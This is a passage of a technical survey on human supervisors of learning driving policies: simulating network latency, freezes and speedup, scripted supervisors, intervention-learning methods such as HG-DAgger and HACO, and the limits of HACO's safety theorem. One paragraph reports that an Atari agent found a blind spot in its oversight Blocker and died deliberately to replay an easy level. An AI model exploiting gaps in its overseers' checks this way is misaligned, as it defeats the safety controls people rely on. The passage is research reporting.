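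### Which clock should the queue use?

The queues above count simulation steps, so their delay is fixed in simulated time. *LAVQA* (2025), which tests a system that puts questions to a remote human, uses CARLA's synchronous mode in a similar way to make its tests of delayed human input repeatable. An experimenter can instead give each image a release time on the wall clock. As explained earlier, speedup then multiplies the latency as well as the reaction time. The choice of clock also changes the wait that the supervisor feels, as this table shows for a delay of 0.3 seconds:

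| Speedup factor | Queue in simulated time: supervisor waits | Queue in simulated time: car responds late by | Queue in wall-clock time: supervisor waits | Queue in wall-clock time: car responds late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 0.15 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |

The car's lateness here is in simulated seconds and excludes the supervisor's reaction time.

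With a queue in simulated time, the supervisor feels a shorter delay as the simulation speeds up. Since people adapt to the delay they feel, comparing k = 1 with k = 3 would mix the effect of the speedup with the effect of the shorter delay. A wall-clock queue keeps the felt delay constant, but small variations in the computer's speed change which image the supervisor sees, so no two runs are quite alike.

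A queue that counts steps can imitate a wall-clock delay if the experimenter changes its length with the speed:

steps in queue = k × latency / step length

For a latency of 0.3 seconds and a step of 0.05 seconds, the two queues together need 6 steps at k = 1, 12 at k = 2 and 18 at k = 3. As long as the computer keeps pace, this keeps the felt delay constant and makes runs repeatable.

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) used a queue of this kind in a simulated copy of its miniature car, giving the driving policy images up to 300 ms old. The policy completed all four routes even at the longest delay. But the car was driving at 0.15 metres per second, so it moved less than 5 centimetres in 300 ms, and the result is weak evidence about cars at normal speeds.

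### Jitter, lost packets and frozen pictures

To add jitter, the program can draw a new delay for each image from a random distribution. Some images will then be ready before older ones, and the program has to discard any image that arrives after a newer one so that the screen never jumps back in time. This favours images with short delays, so the images the supervisor sees have a shorter average delay than the distribution. Alternatively, each image can wait for the one before it. One long delay then holds up all the images behind it, which is closer to what happened in the Minneapolis measurements.

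The program can also drop data at random, but the effect depends on what it drops. A network splits each image into packets. If an image needs ten packets and the network loses 5% of packets independently, about 40% of images will lose at least one, and those images may arrive damaged without error correction. In a test reported at the VERDI workshop in 2023, people drove in CARLA over a link with artificial faults. Losing 5% of packets clearly shortened the time to collision and affected how often drivers reversed their steering.

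Real freezes last longer than a single image. Suppose the supervisor's picture is frozen 1% of the time. If the program shows 20 images a second and drops 1% of them independently, nearly every freeze lasts a twentieth of a second, and the supervisor may not notice. If freezes last two seconds on average, one begins about every 200 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres during a two-second freeze. A program can produce such bursts by switching at random between a working state and a frozen state, with a low chance of switching at each step. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for remote surgery over poor networks, supports treating bursts separately, because conditions with similar average picture quality led to different results. In the satellite condition, where images were lost in bursts, operators completed 71% of trials and lost the object they were moving in 15%.

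The experimenter also has to decide what the car does when commands stop arriving. Couto and colleagues' real miniature car repeats the last safe command, then sets its speed to zero after 500 ms without a new one. In a simulator, this timer is part of the car, so it should run in simulated time. At k = 3, a network pause of 0.2 wall-clock seconds lasts 0.6 simulated seconds and would stop the car. An experimenter who overlooks this may mistakenly attribute stops caused by the timer to supervisors.

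### Two working platforms

Khalil and Kwon built the Latency-Aware Vision Teleoperation testbed, or LAVT, for the 180 runs described earlier. One computer runs CARLA and simulates the car. It compresses the camera images and sends them over Wi-Fi to a second computer, which serves as the operator's desk and sends commands back. A Linux tool called NetEm delays the outgoing data on each computer, so the experimenter can set the image delay and the command delay separately.

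LAVT sends real video through a real network, so it includes compression and buffering effects that a simple queue leaves out. A human can drive over the same link, but the published runs used a steering program and excluded jitter and packet loss. NetEm applies its delays in wall-clock time, so speeding up CARLA would make them longer in simulated time.

AVSimulation, the company behind the commercial simulator SCANeR, describes an add-on that takes its delays from a real mobile network. The add-on's developers sent test messages from a phone on a 4G network to three servers and recorded the round-trip times for ten minutes each:

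| Distance to server (km) | Average round trip (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 10 |
| 1,500 | 68 | 9 |
| 18,000 | 321 | 5 |

The add-on holds steering and pedal signals in one buffer and camera images in another. It sets each delay to the nearest millisecond and can change it up to once a second. In the test, a driver tried to follow a painted line through a 90-degree bend at 100 km/h, and the program recorded the car's distance from the line every 0.2 metres. The driver did about as well with the two nearer servers as with no delay. With the farthest server, the car strayed much farther from the line. At 100 km/h, the car travels 8.9 metres in 321 ms.

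These recordings leave out some of the worst problems of real networks. The test messages did not carry video, and the standard deviations are far too small for the recordings to include the multi-second delays seen on moving cars in Minneapolis. A delay that changes at most once a second cannot reproduce a freeze of a few tenths of a second. A round-trip time also already covers both directions, so applying all of it to each buffer would double the network delay.

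### Measuring the simulator's own delay

A simulator has some latency even when the added delay is set to zero. In addition to the 62 ms video delay mentioned earlier, LAVT had a built-in command delay of 8 to 10 ms. In the condition with the longest added delays, 225 ms for video and 100 ms for commands, the measured delays were about 287 and 108 ms, for a total of about 395 ms instead of 325. At k = 3, LAVT's built-in latency of about 70 ms would make the car respond about 0.2 simulated seconds late even with no added delay.

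LAVT measures the video delay by writing the time into a small square of pixels in each image before compression and reading it after the image arrives. This requires the two computers' clocks to agree. If the software's estimate of the difference between them is off by 20 ms, one direction will seem 20 ms slower and the other 20 ms faster, but the measured round-trip time will still be correct.

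Time stamps also miss any delay before the first stamp and after the last. Couto and colleagues found a median video delay of 27 ms from time stamps on their real miniature car. When they pointed its camera at a millisecond clock on a screen, they measured 65 ms. The additional delay came from the screen that showed the clock and from the camera's exposure and readout. A simulator has no physical camera, but drawing each image and showing it on a screen both add delay. According to CARLA's documentation, camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late. At 20 frames a second, that delay is 0.1 seconds of simulated time unless the program waits for the right image.

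The most reliable way to check a simulator's latency is to adapt the whole-loop test used on the Luxembourg car. An experimenter can put a sensor on the steering wheel, program a patch of the screen to turn white when the simulated wheels move, and put a light detector over the patch. Provost and colleagues estimated that their 2025 tests, which used magnets on the steering wheels, were accurate to within 10 to 15 ms. Nearly all of the error came from sensor placement, because a sensor that is one degree off shifts the measurement by about 10 ms when the wheel turns at 100 degrees a second. The clocks on their two recording devices differed by only about 0.3 ms on average, and in a simulator a single device can record both signals. The experimenter should repeat the test at every speedup factor, because a busier computer may take longer to draw each image, and should subtract the measured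 latency from the latency the experiment calls for to find how much delay to add.

### Who plays the supervisor?

Human participants make the errors under study, but they are slow, they tire, and each supervises differently. A scripted supervisor can repeat the same drive thousands of times. It also makes speedup easy to study. No human has to react in real time, so the simulation can run as fast as the computer allows, and the speedup factor k only lengthens the scripted reaction time. However, each script reproduces only some human errors.

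Peng and colleagues used a trained expert. They first trained a driving policy for 20 million steps in the simulator MetaDrive, and then let it supervise a beginner policy. The expert takes over when it considers the beginner's action improbable:

take over if probability of the beginner's action, according to the expert < 0.05

The expert program that acts as supervisor is never distracted and has no reaction time. It also judges each command before the car acts on it, whereas a human has to wait until the mistake becomes visible. To imitate a remote supervisor, an experimenter would have to delay both the images the expert receives and its takeover. The expert does make mistakes, reaching its destination in only about 80% of drives and crashing in about 10%, but the errors of an imperfectly trained program may differ from those of a hurried person.

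A steering controller such as the one in LAVT is simpler and isolates the effect of latency on steering. But it drives the whole time and never has to decide whether to intervene, so it cannot produce a late or missed intervention.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a psychological model of the first seconds after a takeover. The simulated driver misjudges the distance to other cars, with larger errors for cars further away. It is especially averse to objects that approach quickly, and it executes each command between 0 and 2 seconds after deciding on it. The model learned to drive by trial and error under these limits. The researchers tested it against 41 people who took over a simulated car at 100 km/h to avoid roadworks. A version that adjusted the limits to each driver's behaviour predicted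 dangerous takeovers earlier than one with fixed limits.

This is the best of these models for imitating clumsy driving after a takeover. It does not model what happens before the takeover, because the people in the experiment were prompted to take over. It also needs care when the simulation is sped up. A reaction time of 1 wall-clock second is 10 of the model's steps at k = 1 but 30 at k = 3, and the model was trained only on delays of up to 20 steps.

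Simulating missed interventions requires a model of attention. *HMIway-env*, by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, simulates a driver who switches at random between being attentive and distracted, and who repeats the previous action while distracted. A supervisor who is only watching would therefore continue to do nothing. The average lapse lasts 1/p steps, where p is the chance per step of becoming attentive again. The paper's example uses p = 0.8, so its lapses average 1.25 steps, which would be far too short to matter at 20 steps a second. Lapses of 3 wall-clock seconds would require p = 1/60 at k = 1 and p = 1/180 at k = 3, because a person's lapse takes the same wall-clock time however fast the simulation runs. The researchers checked their model by asking people how distracted the driver seemed in video clips, which is weaker evidence than measurements of real lapses.

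The timing of takeovers can also come from human data. *Q-OIL* compared the moments when its eight participants intervened with the moments when they did not. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same in both cases, but interventions tended to follow a period in which the robot had stopped making progress. The paper therefore proposes this rule:

chance of takeover = high if (value now − value a short time ago) < threshold, otherwise low

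Here "value" is a trained program's estimate of how well the task is likely to go. For the corrections, the researchers used a half-trained policy that succeeded in 50 to 70% of attempts, because people's corrections were imperfect too. They then used this scripted supervisor to rank six learning methods, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real users. The ranking from a supervisor that reacted only to single bad actions matched less well. This is encouraging, but six methods and eight people are few, and the task was to move objects with a robot arm. A supervisor of a car may have to intervene to prevent a collision even when the car is making good progress.

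*Generative Model-based Simulation of Driver Behavior when Using Control Input Interface* (Yun, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that simulates human steering, trained on simulated off-road driving by 19 people. The network's variation in speed and position was similar to that of 14 of the same drivers, but it took 11 seconds longer to finish the course. It does not model the decision to take over and has no latency setting.

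| Scripted supervisor | What it imitates | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained expert with a takeover rule | Correcting a bad action | Reaction time, distraction, waiting for the error to show |
| Steering controller | Steering from old images | Every decision about when to intervene |
| Psychological takeover model | Misjudged distances and late commands after a takeover | Failing to notice the error |
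| Distracted driver | Lapses of attention | Hesitation and misjudgement while attentive |
| Progress-based rule | Waiting until the task is going badly | Sudden dangers, steering under latency |
| Network trained on human steering | Natural variation in driving | Takeover decisions, latency |

A realistic script would combine lapses of attention, a takeover rule based on recent progress, a reaction time that scales with k, and imperfect steering based on old images. The experimenter could fit it to human results from a few combinations of latency and speedup, then check whether it predicts human errors in a combination it has not seen. Trusting the script in conditions where nobody has tested people would be reasonable only if it passes this check.

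### A proposal for crossing latency with speedup

No published study appears to have varied both latency and simulation speed while a human supervised a learning vehicle. The closest is probably a study by Zhu and colleagues, in which people supervised a policy in simple two-dimensional traffic. The researchers asked participants to tolerate more error as the policy improved. After each intervention, participants rated how late it had been, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that they could not prevent. The researchers did not set a latency in seconds or change the simulation speed. Participants still sometimes intervened too late, so an experiment on latency needs a condition with as little delay as possible.

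The following design is therefore a proposal. It has nine conditions, which combine three round-trip latencies, measured in wall-clock time, with speedup factors of 1, 2 and 3. The first latency is the lowest the equipment allows, perhaps 0.1 seconds, and the others are 0.3 and 0.5 seconds.

A tenth condition would test whether speedup causes harm beyond the delay it adds. With a reaction time of 1 second and a latency of 0.1 seconds, the effective delay at a speedup of k = 2 is 2.2 simulated seconds. A latency of 1.2 seconds at normal speed gives the same effective delay. If supervisors make more errors at k = 2 than in this matched condition, the likely reason is that events follow one another too quickly. The matched condition also makes steering harder, so missed interventions and wrong actions should be compared separately.

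The first part of the experiment would measure only the supervisors. Everyone would watch the same fixed policy make the same 12 errors in 12 simulated minutes. If the policy learned, good supervisors would soon improve it and have fewer errors to catch. All ten conditions would take 78 minutes of watching. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), an experiment on drivers who take over an automated car after texting, shows that such a schedule is practical. Its participants trained for about ten minutes, including practice takeovers, and then completed six drives with three takeovers each. The order of the conditions varied between participants, and everyone could take a break after each drive.

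Practice should continue until each person reaches a set standard, as it did in *VISTA*, because a fixed ten minutes would leave some people still learning. Varying the order of speeds is especially important because experience at one speed may affect performance at another. In the tank gunnery experiment, the group that practised at three speeds in random order did best (*Teaching high-performance skills using above-real-time training*). Repeating the first condition at the end would show how much people had improved or tired.

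For each error, the log would record the time from its start to the takeover, in both wall-clock and simulated seconds, and whether the supervisor missed it. The log would also help explain wrong actions. If a command was safe for the scene on the screen but unsafe when the car executed it, latency is the likely cause. If it was already unsafe for the scene on the screen and still unsafe when executed, the supervisor misjudged the situation. To find unnecessary takeovers, the experimenter can replay the drive up to the takeover and let the policy continue alone. This requires exact repetition, for which CARLA's documentation advises switching on synchronous mode before loading the world, reloading the world for every run and fixing the random seed for traffic.

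One error a minute would keep supervisors more alert than an hour of uneventful driving would, so this part would probably underestimate missed interventions. A few long sessions with only one or two errors would help show by how much.

In the second part, the policy would learn. Every supervisor would start with an identical copy, and a different group of people would supervise in each condition. At k = 3, half an hour of supervision produces 90 simulated minutes of driving, so the experimenter should save the policy after 30 simulated minutes as well as at the end. Comparing policies after equal amounts of driving shows whether speedup made the supervision less effective at teaching the policy, and comparing them after equal amounts of the supervisor's time shows whether the additional driving compensated for that.

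The trained policies would then drive alone, without added latency, on roads not used in training. Peng and colleagues used 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing, with 100 test drives per evaluation, and repeated each training run eight times. With 100 drives, a policy with a true crash rate of 10% will usually show a rate between 4% and 16%, so detecting small differences would take more drives. It would also take more supervisors, because even 1,000 test drives of one policy still reflect only one person's supervision.

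## How does a vehicle learn from interventions, and how much does its safety depend on the supervisor?

A supervisor can prevent most of a learning policy's crashes, but only if they rarely miss an unsafe action and rarely take one themselves. The timing of their interventions also affects what the policy learns, to a degree that depends on the learning method. Four methods published between 2017 and 2022 use different records of the supervisor's behaviour and make different assumptions about its reliability.

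### Training a program to block dangerous actions

The Atari study described earlier used a method called Human Intervention RL (reinforcement learning). When the human blocked an action, the system substituted a safe one and penalized the learning program. A neural network called the Blocker later took over the blocking. It learned from records of each situation, the proposed action and whether the human had blocked it.

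Saunders and colleagues had a human oversee each game for 4.5 hours. In Pong and Space Invaders, the human and the Blocker together prevented every catastrophe, while programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed because it did not recognise the danger in one corner of the screen. The learning program could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level, and it found that corner after 16 million frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The overseers were two of the researchers, working with a slowed-down game. Even in these favourable conditions, they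 made enough mistakes to leave gaps in the Blocker, and the program had millions of frames in which to find them.

Penalties alone did not make the programs safe. One program still attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 games after it had mastered Pong, because further training made it forget the penalty. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random variation in its actions. A policy that is still learning may therefore need a supervisor or a Blocker even after it has begun to drive well.

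The method assumes that the human can judge an action before it takes effect, which a remote supervisor of a moving car cannot do. The researchers also chose catastrophes that the right action could avert at the last moment, and pointed out that only some driving accidents can be averted that late.

### Copying what the supervisor does during a takeover

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a human take over from the policy and keep control until they hand it back. The name is short for human-gated DAgger. The method adapts DAgger, in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations that the policy gets into. In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the car obeys the expert or the policy. An expert who turns the wheel may then find that nothing happens, which feels like a lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues suspected that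 this made the recorded actions worse.

The system records pairs of sensor readings and human actions only during takeovers. It adds these pairs to the earlier demonstrations and retrains the policy on the combined data to copy the human actions.

The researchers tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. Each policy started from 10,000 recorded human actions and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The final tests used a real car with simulated obstacles:

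| Training method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference, as the paper acknowledges. HG-DAgger also did better in the simulated tests, where it learned faster and more steadily than the other two.

HG-DAgger assumes that the human recognises danger and reacts quickly. According to a footnote in the paper, the method is unsuitable where an expert cannot do so. At k = 3, a supervisor with a reaction time of 1 second and a latency of 0.5 seconds has an effective delay of 4.5 simulated seconds, which hardly meets the assumption of a quick reaction.

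The timing of takeovers also sets a safety threshold. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the system measures how much they disagree when the human takes over. The threshold is the average disagreement over the most recent 25% of takeovers. In simulation, policies that started in situations above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as those that started below it. A supervisor who reacts late would probably take over when the networks already disagreed more, and so set the threshold too high. The researchers found that a fairly small increase in the threshold was enough to classify dangerous parts of the road as safe.

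HG-DAgger discards the policy's own driving, including the mistake that led to the takeover. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that retraining without this data can change the policy so much that it starts making new mistakes. Their alternative, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps both the policy's driving and the takeovers, and draws equally from each during training. There is usually less takeover data, so each takeover sample counts for more. They developed the method for remote operators, who watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and controlled it by moving a phone.

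### Learning from the moments before a takeover

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses the timing of the takeover. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, labels undisturbed driving good and the last part before a takeover bad, and it copies the human's own driving. If the human takes over late, the start of the takeover can also count as a bad situation, though the policy still learns the human's actions there.

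The policy learns a score for every action in every situation, with higher scores for worse actions, and always chooses the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores towards three conditions, in which B is a fixed threshold:

score ≤ B for good driving

score > B for bad driving

score of the human's action < score of any other action, during a takeover

With this method, a policy learned from scratch to avoid collisions using a few hundred samples of human driving, about one minute's worth. Spencer and colleagues argue that HG-DAgger teaches a policy only to recover from trouble, while their method also teaches it to stay out of trouble.

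In return, the method needs better timing from the supervisor. It assumes that the human takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough. Suppose a drive lasts 20 seconds before a takeover and the researchers label the last 10%, or 2 seconds, as bad. If the policy's error began 3 seconds before the takeover, the first second of the error is labeled as good. A longer bad period would fix this case, but it would label good driving as bad whenever the supervisor reacted quickly.

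Missed interventions do more harm in Expert Intervention Learning than in HG-DAgger. In the earlier cyclist example, HG-DAgger would learn nothing from the unsafe overtaking, whereas Expert Intervention Learning would count it as good driving. Later methods also learn from undisturbed driving. For example, *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how people decide to intervene, and uses the model to learn from moments with and without an intervention.

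### Learning from takeovers without a reward

Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO, uses reinforcement learning but needs no reward from the simulator. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, instead derive a substitute from the takeovers. During a takeover, the system records both the human's action and the action the policy would have taken. It then trains a value function, Q, to minimise:

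I × (Q of the policy's action − Q of the human's action)

Here I is the switch described earlier, so this applies only during takeovers. Training therefore raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the policy proposed. These values also spread to earlier situations, so the policy learns to move toward situations where a human would approve of its actions.

This alone would encourage the policy to provoke takeovers, because human driving has a high value. HACO therefore charges the policy a cost at the first step of each takeover:

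cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the human's action

Here each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the supervisor's and the policy's vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers chose this measure partly because humans intervene late. By the time the supervisor takes over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction.

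A policy trained with a fixed penalty learned to stay at the starting point, and one trained with no penalty learned to drive straight for the edge of the road. Neither completed a test drive, though each result comes from only one training run.

The main experiment used the simulator MetaDrive, with separate sets of 50 scenes for training and testing. The table includes the reinforcement-learning method with the highest success rate of the five that the researchers tested:

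| Driver | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Human | none | none | 0.16 | 98% |

HACO trained for about 50 minutes, with the human driving for 28% of the steps. It matched the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning with about 1% of the collisions. In the CARLA simulator, HACO and another reinforcement-learning method both completed only 35% of test drives in an unfamiliar town, but HACO used 8,000 training steps instead of 500,000.

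Even so, 30 collisions in 50 minutes is one every 100 seconds, and the supervisor was sitting at the simulator's controls with no added latency. The trained policy also collided about five times as often per drive as the human.

Li and colleagues then asked the human to intervene less often but for longer each time. The resulting policy completed only 39.7% of test drives, compared with 83% for the policy trained with frequent, short interventions. This suggests that the style of supervision matters a lot. However, the researchers ran the test only once, changed the frequency and length of interventions together, and did not delay them, so the test cannot show how much harm late interventions do. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, a follow-up by a different group, report exactly the same 39.7% and nearly identical figures for reward and collisions, so it would be unwise to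 count their result as independent confirmation.

The policy also learned the supervisor's caution. Humans usually slowed the car to rescue it from danger, and the trained policy drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Since people tend to slow down when latency rises, a supervisor working with a delay might train an even more cautious policy.

### HACO's safety theorem

The HACO paper also proves a limit on how dangerous supervised training can be. In its exact form, the theorem is:

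V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)]

V measures the risk while the policy and the supervisor share control. It adds up the chance of entering an unsafe state at each future step, with the weight on each chance shrinking by a factor of γ per step so that later steps count for less. HACO's training used γ = 0.99, so the weights add up to 100 and V is roughly the expected number of failures in the next 100 steps, or 10 seconds at the pace of the experiment. Its highest possible value is 100, for a car that fails at every step.

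The other terms describe the supervisor:

- ε is the rate of wrong actions. In every situation, the chance that the human's own action leads to an unsafe state is at most ε.
- κ is the rate of missed interventions, which the paper describes as the chance per step that the human lets an unsafe action pass. In the mathematics it is an area. Among all combinations of steering and acceleration, some are unsafe but acceptable to the human, and κ is the largest area that these cover in any situation.
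- K′ is the supervisor's tolerance, the largest area covered by all the actions they would let pass, safe or unsafe. If steering and acceleration both range from −1 to 1, the total area is 4, and a supervisor who accepts a quarter of all actions has a tolerance of 1.

The proof starts with a human who drives alone. Their risk is at most ε at every step, so their total is at most ε/(1 − γ). A standard result, the performance difference lemma, then gives the risk when the policy shares control:

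V = human's risk + average extra risk per step/(1 − γ)

The extra risk of an action is the risk if the car takes that action and the human drives from then on, minus the risk if the human drives from the start. The human's own actions add no extra risk on average, so only the policy's permitted actions matter. These add at most κ in immediate risk. They also add at most γεK′/(1 − γ) in later risk, because the human who would drive from then on makes mistakes too. Putting the terms together gives:

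V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ε + κ + γεK′/(1 − γ)]

The formula above has ε where the published theorem has ε². The square appears without explanation in the last line of the proof and is almost certainly a slip. An earlier paper by the same group, *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), proves a similar theorem with ε. *HAIM-DRL* repeats the ε².

The published formula is nevertheless true, because a shorter argument gives a stricter limit. At any step, the car enters an unsafe state either because the human acted wrongly, with a chance of at most ε, or because the human let an unsafe action pass, with a chance of at most κ. Therefore:

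V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ)

This limit is never higher than the published one and does not involve tolerance. A tolerant supervisor is dangerous only if some of the actions they tolerate are unsafe.

Both arguments hold only if κ is a probability rather than an area. A policy might choose the same unsafe action nearly every time, even if that action lies within a tiny area. The safest definition of κ is the chance that the policy proposes an unsafe action and the supervisor lets it pass. κ then also depends on the policy, and can fall as the policy improves even if the supervisor gets no better.

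### What the limit means for a delayed supervisor

The error rates in this table are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them. For the attentive supervisor, they add up to 0.001 per step, which matches HACO's record of 30 collisions in 30,000 steps. The delayed supervisors make 10 and 50 times as many errors, and both have twice the tolerance. The last three columns give the upper limit on V.

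| Supervisor | ε | κ | K′ | Published formula | Formula the proof supports | Shorter argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.002 | 0.008 | 2 | 1.1 | 41 | 1.0 |
| Badly delayed | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2 | 7.0 | 203 | 5.0 |

A limit of 0.10 means that the chance of a failure in roughly the next 10 seconds is at most about 10%. A limit of 1 or more does not restrict that chance, because even certain failure would satisfy it. A limit between 1 and 100 still restricts the number of failures, but that number cannot exceed 100, so the limit of 203 in the table restricts neither.

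The formula that the proof supports becomes uninformative at a very low error rate. With a tolerance of 1 and no missed interventions, it reaches 1 when ε is 0.0001, or one wrong action in about 17 minutes of human driving. The formula from the shorter argument reaches 1 only when wrong actions and missed interventions together average one per 100 steps, or one every 10 seconds, and at that rate it would be obvious without a theorem that supervision was failing.

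For a whole training session, the same reasoning gives a simpler limit:

expected failures ≤ number of steps × (ε + κ)

In a session of 30,000 steps, this allows up to 30 failures with the attentive supervisor, 300 with the delayed one and 1,500 with the badly delayed one. At k = 3, a 50-minute session would contain 90,000 steps. The limit for the attentive supervisor would rise to 90 failures even if their error rate per step stayed the same, and the longer effective delay would probably raise that rate.

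### The supervisor eventually leaves

The theorem limits failures only during supervised training, not when the policy drives alone. HACO's own tests show that results under supervision and alone can differ widely. The policy that headed for the edge of the road did so because a human had always taken over in time. It failed every test drive, even though a perfect supervisor would have kept the limit on V at zero throughout its training. HG-DAgger caused nearly as few collisions in training as HACO, but its policy completed only 4% of test drives.

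A supervisor also needs more than low error rates to teach well. A supervisor who took over at the slightest doubt would let few unsafe actions pass, but the policy would get little practice at driving for itself. One who always intervened just before a crash would have the same low κ as one who intervened early, as long as the car never entered an unsafe state. However, this supervisor would provide only the last-moment demonstrations described earlier.

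### Delay breaks the assumption of a small error rate

The theorem requires ε and κ to be small in every situation. The experiments came close to this by using skilled people in good conditions. *HAIM-DRL* used one supervisor, who had seven years' driving experience and was allowed to fail at most once. A delayed supervisor cannot meet the theorem's requirement, however skilled they are.

Suppose the supervisor's effective delay is 1.3 seconds, or 13 steps at HACO's pace. If the policy suddenly steers towards a van, the car carries out every action during those 13 steps because the supervisor's response has not yet reached it. κ then equals the policy's full probability of acting unsafely, which may be close to 1. The theorem still holds with κ = 1, but its limit on V is then at least 100, which is too high to constrain V.

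The definition of an unsafe action causes a related problem because it covers only the next step. If a car at 50 km/h is 6 metres from the van, about half its stopping distance, and has no room to swerve, even a perfect driver will hit it. If "unsafe" means a collision, then ε is 1 in the last step before impact, through no fault of the supervisor. Researchers could instead count a state as unsafe once a crash is unavoidable. The supervisor must then act before that point, which comes almost a second before the impact and is much harder to recognise than the crash.

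A single worst-case rate also doesn't show where the errors happen. Delay raises the error rate most at high speed, because the car travels further before it responds. Suppose a supervisor's combined error rate is 0.0001 per step in 95% of the driving and 0.02 in the remaining 5%, which is at high speed. Over 30,000 steps, that would cause about 33 failures, 30 of them at high speed. The theorem applies the worst-case rate of 0.02 to every step, so its upper limit is 600 failures.

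Using the average rate of 0.0011 instead would predict the right total for the session but badly underestimate the danger at particular moments. It gives a V of 0.11, while a car entering a three-second fast stretch has a V of about 0.5 from that stretch alone. The average can also change during training. If the policy became more confident and spent 10% of its time in fast situations, it would cause about 63 failures per session, even though the supervisor would be no worse in either kind of situation.

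A more useful estimate would give each kind of situation its own rate:

expected failures = number of steps × sum of (share of steps in each situation × error rate there)

A simulator's logs can supply these numbers, and the estimate would show which changes would prevent the most failures. In the example, perfect supervision during the slow 95% of driving would prevent only 3 of the 33 failures, while halving the time spent in fast situations would prevent about 15.

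## What do late and mistaken interventions do to the learned policy?

A supervisor's errors stay in the training data and affect how the policy drives after the supervisor has left.

### Twenty-six faulty steps

Suppose a policy starts drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and the drift is visible immediately. With a reaction time of 1 second and a latency of 0.3 seconds, the supervisor's effective delay is 1.3 seconds at normal speed. At 20 recorded steps a second, the log contains 26 steps of faulty driving before the takeover. The car has moved 0.65 metres by then, so a 1.8-metre-wide car that started in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane is still just inside the line. At double speed (k = 2), the effective delay is 2.6 simulated seconds, the log contains 52 faulty steps, and the car is 0.45 metres over the line.

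A method that copied the whole log would teach the policy to drift. HG-DAgger avoids this by copying only the supervisor's driving, but then the data don't show how to correct a drift as it starts. The supervisor steers back through the same positions, but with the car already pointing towards the centre of the lane, so the policy gets no example of what to do when the car is 30 centimetres off-centre and still heading outwards.

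A policy that plans several seconds ahead can learn to correct its mistakes as late as the human supervisor did. Ren and colleagues' model plans the next 6 seconds of driving and replaces the plan ten times a second. If engineers train it to copy the recorded path, then 2 seconds before a takeover, the path it learns to copy consists of 2 seconds of the policy's own faulty driving, followed by 4 seconds of human correction. The car executes only the beginning of each plan, which is the faulty part, so it starts to correct itself only when it reaches the kind of situation in which the human took over.

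Other methods use the steps before a takeover as a warning. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a driving model that also produces language, keeps the last 20 frames (1 second) before the takeover. It labels them with verbal feedback, such as an instruction to slow down, but not with correct driving actions, because nobody was driving correctly at the time. Its supervisor is a program, so takeovers can be prompt. With a human supervisor, the same window would cover 20 of the 26 faulty steps at k = 1, but only 20 of the 52 at k = 2.

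In a real log, it is often unclear when an error began. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for training robots on human takeovers, an annotator marked an interval for each failure, from the earliest frame at which it might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly happened. The target length was 10 to 40 frames, which at 20 frames a second would be an uncertainty of half a second to 2 seconds, about as long as the delay in the example.

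Some takeovers do not follow an error. The driving dataset *InterScenes* (2026) includes cases where drivers took over before the measured risk became critical because they expected the situation to get worse. A method that treats the last second before every takeover as bad driving could penalise reasonable driving in these cases.

### Missed interventions and overcorrections

If the policy spends 3 seconds overtaking a cyclist too closely and the supervisor does nothing, Expert Intervention Learning counts those 60 unsafe steps as good driving. If the supervisor catches the next such overtaking and the method labels the last second before the takeover as bad, the data then contain 20 steps that discourage the manoeuvre and 60 that encourage it. Korkmaz and Bıyık needed only a few interventions because their method also learns from moments without one, but those moments are less informative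 if the supervisor often misses errors.

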